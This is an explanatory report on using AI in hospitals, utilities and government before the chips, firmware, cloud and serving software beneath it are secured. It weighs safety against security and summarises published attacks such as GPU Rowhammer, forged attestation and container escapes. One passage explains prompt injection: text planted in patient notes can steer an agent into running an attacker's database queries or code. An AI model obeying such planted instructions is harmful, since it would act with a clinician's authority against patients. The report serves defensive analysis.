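# Should AI Be Used in Critical Missions Before the Systems Beneath It Are Secured?

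## AI in hospitals, infrastructure and government, and the systems it runs on

Hospitals, electricity and water systems, government offices and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) every day. It runs on chips, software, data and outside suppliers, and attackers can exploit weaknesses in any of these. People who study or run such systems disagree about whether to use AI in them before these layers are secured. Some hold that doing so is a safety failure in itself, even if no attack ever comes. Others answer that no computer system is ever fully secure, and that delay also harms patients and the public. The practical question behind this disagreement is what evidence an organisation should have before it uses AI for this kind of work.

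A critical mission is a use of AI in which failure can kill or injure people, or stop an essential service or a vital function of the state. Because the term applies to uses, not buildings, a hospital's use of AI to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse is a critical mission, but its use of AI to code the same patient's bill usually is not. US law applies a related test to assets. The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, the starting point for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Private companies make up about 80% of the owners and operators of such infrastructure in the United States, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, so a company usually decides whether to bring AI into a power grid.

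### What AI does there, and with how much authority

Uses of AI differ in how far a wrong output can get before a person has a chance to stop it. At the lowest level of authority, the AI advises a person, who decides and acts. At the next level, it prepares an action that takes effect once a person approves it. At the highest level, it acts alone, without anyone checking the individual case first.

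Most hospital AI is advisory, and much of it is predictive AI, which calculates a risk score from a patient's data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Use grew fastest in billing and scheduling, however, so the rise in adoption does not mean an equal rise in use for critical missions. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

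Generative AI, which produces text or images, came later. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* that 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed hospitals had it in their records system in 2024. More recent figures from the consultancy Deloitte, cited by HIT Consultant (2026), suggest that many health systems use it but few use it throughout. About 30% ran it at scale in selected areas, and 2% across the whole organisation. According to IntuitionLabs, 81% of American physicians reported "any awareness or use" of AI by early 2026, but that figure includes doctors who have only heard of it.

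One common generative tool drafts replies to patients' messages for a clinician to review and approve. A bolder pilot outside the hospital, in Utah, uses the company Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions or handling controlled substances, and in the current phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, the doctors agreed 69% of the time and thought it overly cautious in the rest. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

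The Utah pilot also shows how easily a use can change level, since the doctor's approval can be removed while the drugs and patients stay the same. The company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

Medicine was using autonomous AI before the current wave of chatbots. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, with no physician reviewing the image at the point of care. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that in a trial with 900 patients, the system caught 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It only refers people to a specialist and does not treat them.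 Its maker says more than 1,000 clinics use it, but AI-based eye screening was still little used from 2019 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* describes an analysis of those years in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had it.

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Hospitals can still use generative AI because much of their software is not legally a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists administrative support and electronic patient records among the functions that Congress has excluded from that category.

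Utilities use AI mostly for prediction. In a survey that L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* draws on, 62% of utilities used it to forecast energy demand and 53% to predict which equipment would need maintenance. Deloitte surveyed executives of 60 American investor-owned utilities in April 2026 and found the utilities moving from pilots into operations, with inspection, fault detection and outage management furthest along, T&D World reported. In all these uses, AI can be limited to giving advice. The same is true of Genie, a generative AI tool that California's grid operator began to pilot in 2025, the first such use by a US grid operator according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Genie is meant to help staff review outages, and the operator will first judge it by whether they do so faster,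 according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A tool like this would move up to the level of approval if it also wrote the switching order for a power line and sent it once a human operator pressed a button.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes AI moving "from supporting roles into the control loop", the cycle in which a machine measures a physical process and adjusts it. He writes that some operators are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind farms. Agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often without approval of each step. At a battery farm, an agent might decide when to charge and when to sell power. Lee names no site, and he runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, so his account is better evidence of a trend than of how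 widespread it is. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, also see AI becoming essential to running the grid, transport and communications.

Figures for government are older. A report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local ones used AI applications at least several times a week. The report also gives examples of AI use at different levels of authority. Customs and Border Protection uses AI in an advisory role, to analyse border-crossing patterns. The US military has used AI tools for real-time targeting in its operations in Iran, which is use at the approval level as long as an officer authorises each strike. The nearest example of AI acting alone is at the Central Intelligence Agency, whose deputy director said in 2026 that it had recently used AI to create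 its first autonomous intelligence report. Such a report takes no action itself, but it can shape what officials believe about another country. The military is likely to rely on AI more, since in 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's AI system, the Maven Smart System, a permanent programme, aiming to build it into command and control throughout the forces.

### One request, from the screen to the chip and back

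Each of these systems depends on chips, firmware, operating systems, serving software, model files, data, tools and the provider that hosts them, so it is not a single object that a hospital or ministry owns. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) group the places where someone could interfere into five categories: learned models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware.

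In computer security, an attacker is anyone who deliberately tries to make a system do what its owner does not want, such as a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an angry employee. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, but it protects a machine only after whoever runs that machine installs it.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant in the hospital's records system to renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets. The hospital owns the doctor's computer, and the records vendor wrote the program. The same request could be sent by someone with the doctor's stolen password, malicious software on the computer, or an intruder who had tampered with the vendor's updates.

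Before the request leaves the hospital, the program adds the vendor's standing instructions, the patient's notes and perhaps a prescribing guideline. The hospital keeps the notes, but many others add to them, including other clinics, laboratories and patients who send messages. Any of them could plant false data or a sentence worded as a command.

The whole bundle then travels to a provider's servers, often in the data centre of a cloud company, which may not be the firm that built the AI. The cloud company owns the machines and the software that divides each machine among several customers. Its administrators could interfere, and so could an intruder who gained their privileges or another customer who broke through the partition. An attacker who only wants to stop the service can use cruder means, such as physical attack. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March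 2026.

Serving software loads the model on the server, queues requests and returns answers. The provider runs this software but wrote only part of it. The rest comes from shared frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and from many smaller packages that outside programmers maintain. Anyone who slips code into one of those packages can reach every company that installs it, as an attacker did in late 2022 with a counterfeit component for PyTorch.

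The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, set during training. Its developer usually owns it, though a second company may have adjusted it for medical use and a third may have compressed it to run on cheaper machines. People at each of these companies could alter the weights, as could whoever hosts the file for download. Someone who supplied part of the training data could influence the weights without touching the file. Smith and Ingram advise organisations to check a model's digital signature, which shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but not how the model will behave.

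The AI's calculations run on a specialised chip, often a graphics processor. The cloud company may own the chip, but another firm designed it, a factory elsewhere made it, and its supplier provided the firmware, the built-in software that starts before anything else. Someone could tamper with the chip during design, manufacture or shipping, or through a firmware update, and few hospitals could detect it.

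The model's answer then comes back up as text, some of which can be a call to a tool, giving the name of a program and the details to hand it. The records system reads the call and places the order with the pharmacy. The pharmacy system belongs to yet another owner, and it accepts the order because it arrives with the doctor's credentials. An attacker who has interfered anywhere along the way can therefore act with the doctor's authority. In a waterworks, the tool might open a valve. The computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches are called operational technology (OT). Lee recounts that over the past forty years OT has gone from mechanical to digital controls and from isolated to connected networks, so a message from an office system can now reach equipment that workers once had to operate by hand.

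A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its protection to hold, and security engineers try to keep it small. For this one prescription, it includes hardware and software from at least half a dozen organisations. It also grows when the AI is given more authority. A doctor who reads each renewal may catch a bad one from a corrupted model, but once the system acts alone, the model's output goes straight to the pharmacy and the model is in effect part of the base.

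Attestation lets a customer such as a hospital verify remotely, using cryptography, that a server is running the hardware and software it is supposed to run. As the firmware and software load, the server's hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of each and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. The hospital's software compares the fingerprints with the expected ones before it sends any patient data. The server's software may still contain vulnerabilities, and the hospital has to trust the chip's maker to have kept the keys safe.

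### What differs from ordinary software

Much of this stack is the same as the one behind a bank's website, but AI adds behaviour that nobody wrote down. A programmer who wants a pump to stop at a certain pressure writes a rule, and an inspector can find that line in the code. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* explains that a machine-learning system instead learns patterns from large amounts of data and applies them in ways that are not always predictable. If such a system misjudges a patient, its developer can't patch a faulty line and has to retrain the system or build a check around it. Retraining can change other behaviour as well. Damage to a generative model is also harder to notice, because its answers vary with context even when nothing is wrong.

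Dependence on a few shared providers is partly an old problem, and Pendleton and colleagues cite several large cloud outages as a warning. AI adds another shared layer on top of the cloud. A handful of companies build the large general-purpose models that other firms use in their products, and they train those models on overlapping data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many important decisions relying on the same model. The danger is that one fault or attack in a shared component can disable many systems at once, which is known as common-mode failure. Hospitals show a similar concentration among their software vendors. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplied their health records system.

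The remaining difference is that a language model has no dependable way to determine which text it should follow as instructions. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms, hoping that a poorly written program would run them, and programmers learned to prevent this by passing commands and data through separate channels. A language model receives its operator's rules, the doctor's request and the patient's letter as one run of text. Smith and Ingram therefore treat natural language as a route of attack, and the damage it can do depends on the tools the model can use. An agent connected to a database can end up running an attacker's queries, and one with command-line access can run the attacker's code.

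## When an insecure system counts as unsafe

An AI agent that runs an attacker's commands in a hospital's database is insecure. Whether it is also unsafe depends on what those commands can do to patients and on what "safe" means. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or essential services, whatever the cause. Security is protection of a system's confidentiality (its secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with its data or programs) and availability (it keeps running) against deliberate attack. Many specialists instead divide the two by cause. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), defines safety as freedom from harm by random, unintentional events, and security as freedom from deliberate harm.

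### Accidents and adversaries

The division by cause reflects how the professions began. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, traced the methods for building critical computer systems to several separate traditions. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers started from hardware, whose parts fail at random. One of their main remedies was redundancy, in which several components do the same calculation and the system uses the majority result. Safety engineers started from hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm if nothing stops them, such as a drug pump set to ten times the right dose. Security specialists had their own designs and their own ways of checking them. Rushby noted that people already argued a good deal about how safety and security were related.

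*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses the example of a checksum to argue that AI safety and AI security face different kinds of threat. A checksum is a short number computed from a message. The sender attaches it, and the receiver computes it again. If noise on the line has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But a checksum does not protect against a person who alters the message, because that person can compute a new one to match. To stop a forger, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

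Regulation reinforced the split between safety and cyber security. Menon and Vidalis, of the University of Hertfordshire, describe the two fields in the UK as working under very different rules and methods of assessing risk. According to *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (Paul, 2015), safety engineers traditionally left malicious behaviour out of their analysis, until attacks such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, led standards bodies to revise their documents. Leaving it out had made some sense while control systems ran on purpose-built equipment with no outside connection, because an attacker would have had to get into the building.

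### How an attack undermines a safety case

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, argued that those conditions no longer held. They wrote that safety systems now used ordinary commercial hardware, software and network protocols, and that the "air gap" meant to separate them from the outside world was often a myth. The paper is about the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a later article with the same title, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) concluded that a safety case that ignores security is "incomplete and unconvincing".

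Bloomfield and his co-authors sketched a safety case for a device such as a drug infusion pump, then went through it claim by claim, asking what would change if someone meant to cause harm. The list of hazards stayed the same, since an overdose is a hazard whatever causes it, but the likelihood that a hazard would lead to an accident changed.

Some invented figures show how large the change can be. Suppose the pump's software sets a dangerous rate once in 1,000 treatments, and a separate limiter that should catch the error fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, they coincide in one treatment in a million. Now suppose that technicians update both parts from the same laptop, and that in one treatment in 10,000 an intruder has used that laptop to alter both. The chance of an overdose rises to slightly more than one in 10,000, about a hundred times the original estimate. Making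 the limiter ten times more reliable would barely reduce the risk, because almost all of it comes from tampering through the laptop.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Rushby considered this assumption reasonable for physical hardware faults but questionable for design faults, because separately written programs can contain related mistakes. The assumption is even weaker for attacks, because attackers look for weaknesses that the barriers share. Menon and Vidalis point out that a successful breach may disable the backup system or break the separation between safety-critical code and everything else. In December 2015, attackers disconnected 30 substations in Ukraine, cutting power to 80,000 customers. Netkachova and Bloomfield recount that the attackers also wiped control systems and disabled the phone systems, a combination of failures that random faults would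 rarely cause in one afternoon.

The one-in-10,000 figure is also much harder to justify than the other two. An engineer can estimate a limiter's failure rate by running a thousand of them until some break. Nobody can sample attackers that way, and the figure can rise overnight if someone publishes a flaw that every pump of that model shares.

Other claims in the pump's safety case weaken too. Evaluators test one example of the device, so the hospital has to assume that the one it receives is equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues highlight that an attacker in the supply chain could make this assumption false. A hospital that rents an AI model over the internet has the same problem each time the provider changes the model. The safety case also has to hold as attackers improve and existing protections weaken, which may shorten the time that equipment can stay in service. Even the evidence is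 open to attack, because a compromised testing tool could insert malicious code or fail to report what it found.

The 2013 paper works through an outline for an imaginary device and does not measure how often attacks defeat real safety cases. Two of its three authors also worked for Adelard, a firm that makes software for writing such cases. But the central argument doesn't depend on statistics. A risk estimate that omits a whole class of causes is not an estimate of the total risk. The paper's subtitle, "If it's not secure, it's not safe", is a stronger claim than this argument establishes.

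British official guidance adopted the subtitle anyway, along with the sentence about incomplete safety cases. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, later applied the method to a research vehicle that used machine learning to detect objects. They added malicious acts to the possible causes of each hazard and found credible threats to the learning components wherever an attacker could change their inputs or outputs. Parts without machine learning were also vulnerable. Someone who sent false data to the speed planner could drive the vehicle into obstacles that its sensors had already detected, though a production car would have better defences. The paper also warns that a safety case is particularly hard to write when developers build the functions first and add assurance and security step by step. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025)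 still found little guidance on how to structure a joint argument for safety and security.

### Three meanings of "safety failure"

Someone who calls the use of an insecure AI a safety failure may mean that harm occurred, that someone knew of a hazard and left it uncontrolled, or that an organisation used the system without evidence that it was safe, whether or not anyone knew of a particular danger. The same events can count as a safety failure under one of these meanings but not another.

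| Case | Harm occurred | Known hazard left uncontrolled | Used without evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure tool that nobody attacks | No | Only if someone had noticed the weakness | Yes |
| Well-assured tool, breached through an unknown flaw | Yes | No | No |
| Insecure model that only advises, on an isolated machine | No | No, if bad advice can do little damage | No, if the user has checked the isolation and the effect of bad advice |
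| Insecure AI that replaces something less secure | Not necessarily | Yes | Depends on whether the evidence covers the new risks |
| Emergency use with no alternative | Not necessarily | Yes, if staff know the weakness | Yes, unless the standard allows for the emergency |

Suppose a hospital uses AI to set infusion rates, and anyone on its network can log in with the manufacturer's default password. Nobody tries for five years. If a safety failure requires harm, the hospital has not failed, even on the day before an attack, although its patients were at risk the whole time. A test of whether the hospital knew of the hazard is awkward too, because a hospital that looked for weaknesses and found this one would be at fault, while one that never looked would not. The test of evidence is the only one that both hospitals would fail.

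Suppose instead that outside testers had attacked the hospital's tool, the maker had fixed what they found, and nurses had rehearsed setting doses by hand. An intruder then gets in through a flaw that nobody knew about and harms a patient. Investigators should record a safety incident, but the decision to use the tool was sound, as long as it didn't assume that no flaws remained. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to threats that designers planned for from resilience to threats they didn't plan for, and consider the second far harder to achieve. Good evidence therefore covers how staff would notice an intrusion and what would limit the dose. Once the hospital learns of the flaw, it can't carry on as before, because that would leave a known hazard uncontrolled.

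An insecure model can also be safe to use. Say a water company forecasts the next day's demand on a laptop with no network connection, and an engineer reads the forecast and sets the pumps by hand. Anyone who got hold of the laptop could alter the model. But the tanks hold a day's reserve and the level alarms run on separate equipment, so a false forecast would only waste some electricity. "If it's not secure, it's not safe" is therefore false if taken literally. The company still has to check that the laptop is isolated and that a false forecast can't do more harm than that. A hospital would need much more evidence before using the same laptop to calculate drug doses for a tired doctor, particularly because someone could have altered the model before it was installed.

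Replacing one insecure system with another is harder to judge. Imagine that a hospital retires a dosing controller that obeys any command on the network, and installs an AI controller that checks who is sending the command but has weaknesses of its own. The risk falls, but a rule against known hazards would rule out the change because some hazards remain. The test of evidence requires comparing the two systems, including new risks such as dependence on a remote provider. If many hospitals replace different old controllers with the same AI, each may reduce its own risk, but a single flaw could then affect them all, which is known as a common-mode failure. A new system can also be safer than the old one without being safe enough. UK safety regulation requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, as Menon and Vidalis explain, so a hospital that could cheaply fix the remaining weaknesses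 would have little excuse for leaving them.

A test of evidence that is too rigid gives the wrong answer in an emergency. Suppose that after an earthquake, a field hospital with no radiologist uses an untested AI to decide whose scan a surgeon should look at first. Nobody has evidence that the tool is safe, but the alternative is guesswork, and people would die while the hospital waited for proper trials. The evidence required has to depend on the alternatives and the time available. Staff can still try the tool on a few scans with known diagnoses, keep it off the network and record its recommendations. Once radiologists arrive, using it untested is no longer justified.

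With that amendment, only the test of evidence holds in all five cases. Using an insecure AI is a safety failure when an organisation starts or continues to use it without adequate evidence that the risk, including the risk from attack, is acceptable given the realistic alternatives. The failure lies in the decision, so it can occur even if no harm follows. The system itself counts as unsafe when an attacker could use its weakness to cause a hazard and nothing outside the system keeps the risk acceptable. Someone has to define "adequate" and "acceptable" for each sector, and much of the practical disagreement is about those definitions.

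### Objections

Lin and colleagues object to stretching the term "AI safety" beyond unintended harm, and cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which includes malicious use, as an example. They worry that if one word covers everything, funders will lose track of which problem they are paying to solve, and regulators may match the wrong remedy to a risk. Leveson (2020) takes the opposite view and proposes a definition that combines safety and security. She argues that because people make definitions, they should choose ones that help them achieve the property they want.

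The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lin and colleagues themselves describe security as a prerequisite for safety, and they count a crash as a safety failure even when an attacker has hijacked the car. Safety and security teams can use different tools and still contribute to a single judgement about whether patients are at risk.

The objection is stronger against people who would call every software flaw a safety defect, because the label would then not help anyone decide what to fix first. A sensible limit is to count only flaws that have a plausible path to a hazard. The theft of patients' billing addresses is a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't normally put anyone's treatment at risk. Applying the limit takes some analysis because, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, leaked technical details about a device can help an attacker plan a more dangerous intrusion.

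Another objection is that security measures can themselves reduce safety. A pump that locks after three wrong passwords keeps out an intruder, but also a nurse who mistypes while a patient is deteriorating. Bloomfield and colleagues expected such conflicts between security controls and the need for a device to be available, and thought some compromises might be necessary. Safety measures can also help attackers. Engineers design many trains and power plants to stop when something goes wrong, which, Netkachova and Bloomfield observe, makes it relatively easy for an attacker to halt the service. On the research vehicle, a forged signal could have triggered the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. Training an AI model aggressively to resist attacks may also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to Lin and colleagues. A diagnostic tool trained this way might miss more diseases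 every day, even if no one ever attacked it.

This objection is correct, and it is a good reason to check how security controls affect patients before adding them. The safety case still needs to include attackers, because the hospital can weigh a lockout against an intrusion only if it analyzes both together. The hospital might, for example, let any nurse override the lock at the bedside, record each override, and refuse all remote logins.

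### Where European law has taken a side

European Union law now treats some security weaknesses as safety defects. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

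Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products launched "after 9 December 2026", but the 1985 directive it replaces covers only products launched before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed this gap. AI products already on the market generally stay under the old directive. However, a substantial modification counts as a new launch, including one made through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning.

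Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public can rightly expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". These requirements are one factor among several, so a vulnerability does not automatically make a product defective. The qualifier "safety-relevant" also sets much the same limit as requiring a path from flaw to hazard. A claimant has a stronger case if they show that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, because the court then presumes a defect unless the manufacturer rebuts it.

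If a vulnerability makes a product defective, the manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party exploited it. A warning label alone does not make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that controls a product's software can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, but not for the owner's failure to install one.

The directive does not go as far as the test of evidence, because compensation requires damage, so the hospital's insecure pump gives no one a claim if nobody attacks it. If a flaw was unknown, the manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. The European Union defines this as the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew, so a company gains nothing by not looking for flaws. EU countries may restrict or exclude this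 defence under certain conditions.

The directive has two further limits that matter for critical missions. It compensates only natural persons, and it excludes purely economic losses and property used exclusively for work. If an attacker used a flaw in an AI product to black out a city, someone injured as a result could claim, but the grid company could not claim for its burnt-out transformers. Liability also falls on manufacturers, importers and other suppliers. A hospital that buys an AI tool and uses it unchanged is normally none of these, so the directive does not require it to obtain evidence before using the tool on its first patient. Other laws apply earlier. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).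 US law requires makers of networked medical devices to submit security evidence before sale.

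## Weaknesses in hardware, system software and suppliers

A law can require evidence that a product is secure, but the evidence means little unless it specifies which attackers the product should withstand. The same login system may stop an amateur hacker but barely slow a foreign intelligence service. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of hospitals until the systems beneath it are secured therefore has to say which attackers those systems must withstand, because that determines whether the wait would last months or many years.

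### Five levels of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level (SL) that would probably stop each kind. RAND proposed this scale after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories.

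| Level | People and time behind the attack | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
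| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND put angry employees and crime syndicates in one category because defending against either takes about the same investment. An angry employee has far less money than a syndicate but already has access to the building and the network.

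RAND designed its scale of security levels to address the theft of a model's weights, not tampering or outages. A hospital has much more reason to worry about tampering and outages than theft, since an altered model could change a patient's dose and a stolen copy would not. Some defences against theft also do little to prevent tampering. For example, limiting how fast data can leave the building makes a leading model's weights hard to steal because they fill terabytes, but it does little to stop an attacker who only wants to corrupt the model and needs to take out almost no data. A provider's security level is therefore weak evidence that its model is protected from tampering, even when the provider does meet that level.

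The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is one writer's judgement, not an audit, but it fits what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published about itself. The company's standard for its more capable models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. According to a security commentator's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that month that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand states that attack through newly discovered flaws.

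According to the same commentary, Anthropic expects its job to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

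SL5 is further away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements that would let AI companies reach it by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff vetting because these can't be added at short notice. It also requires the protected network to be physically separate from every outside network. That may suit a company's internal research, but a hospital could not send questions over the internet to a model on such a network. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolation soon.

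Requiring SL5 before AI is used in critical missions would exclude most online services for the foreseeable future, while requiring SL3 might exclude few of the leading providers. Existing infrastructure doesn't meet SL5 either. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can already penetrate and disrupt various kinds of the country's critical infrastructure.

### Chips, memory and firmware

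Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can disturb neighbouring rows and flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer also works on graphics processors (GPUs). They produced eight bit flips across four banks of memory on an Nvidia A6000 card. A single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

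Changing one bit can have a large effect because of how computers store weights. A 16-bit weight records its size partly as a power of two, and changing the top bit of that exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the weights around it. The model file on disk stays intact, so checking its digital signature would not detect the change.

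The attacker in this experiment ran a program on the same card as the victim's model. A hospital avoids that situation if its provider gives it cards that no other customer shares. Nvidia advised switching on error-correcting memory, which repairs single bit flips but on this card reduces usable memory by about 6% and speed by up to 10%. The researchers saw no flips on the two other types of card they tested, including the A100, a common data-centre chip.

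In 2026 the Toronto group followed up with GPUBreach, an attack that flips bits in the tables that separate one program's GPU memory from another's. The researchers used it to take control of the whole host computer. Error correction remains the main defence, but it can't reliably repair several flips in the same stretch of memory. A hospital that rents a model through two or three intermediaries also can't easily find out whether error correction is turned on.

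Attestation is supposed to let a customer verify what hardware and software a server is running. It usually comes with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts data in memory so that even the cloud company's administrators can't read it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) attacked both. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret signing keys from fully updated servers. With those keys, they could forge an attestation and make an AI program appear to run under Nvidia's protection when it did not.

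A customer who checked the attestation before sending patient records would have seen nothing wrong. Intel and AMD, whose processors the team attacked, regard physical attacks as outside the scope of these features, and neither planned a fix. The attacker needs physical access to the server and full control of its software. On RAND's scale, the attack takes an amateur's budget and an insider's access, so guards and staff vetting matter more here than any update.

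Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Better designs take years, because a customer has to influence a chip before its maker settles the architecture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that chips found to be insecure may need replacing. That paper considers rival states inspecting each other's data centres, a harsher setting than a hospital's contract with a cloud company.

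Confidential computing is still worth having because it stops many remote attackers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for securing AI, and confidential computing ranked fourth. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security, though they did not list confidential computing among their disclosed interests.

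Attackers can compromise a server through its firmware without physical access. Many servers contain a second, small computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's widely used controller software that let outsiders bypass the login. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, allowed an attacker to take over the server, install malicious firmware or leave the machine unable to start. AMI issued a patch, but server manufacturers then had to build it into their own firmware, and data centres had to install the update. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were already using.

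### Containers and model servers

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, keeping each in a container that has its own files and settings but shares the machine's operating system with the others. Containers that need a GPU get access to it through a piece of Nvidia software. *NVIDIAScape* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in this software that let a malicious container take full control of the machine, including other customers' data and models. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software.

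Nvidia fixed the flaw in July 2025. In September 2024 it had patched another flaw in the same software that allowed escape from a container, but Wiz found a way around that patch and Nvidia had to issue a second. Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers. Virtual machines add a stronger barrier by giving each customer a separate operating system, but they are somewhat less efficient.

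The serving software sits above the container. Wiz reported in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (2025) that an outsider with no password could combine three flaws in Nvidia's popular Triton server to take it over. The intruder could then steal the model, read what users send it, or change its answers. Changed answers would be the worst outcome for a hospital, because the model itself would pass every test while the doctor received altered answers. Nvidia patched the three flaws in August 2025.

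Flaws also spread when programmers copy one another's code. In *ShadowMQ* (2025), the security company Oligo reported the same unsafe method of receiving data in model-serving software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. In some cases, developers had copied the flawed code from another project. Most of the projects had issued fixes by the time Oligo published, but Microsoft's research system had no fix and SGLang's fix was incomplete. If a hospital bought AI tools from two vendors so that one could back up the other, both might still fail under the same attack.

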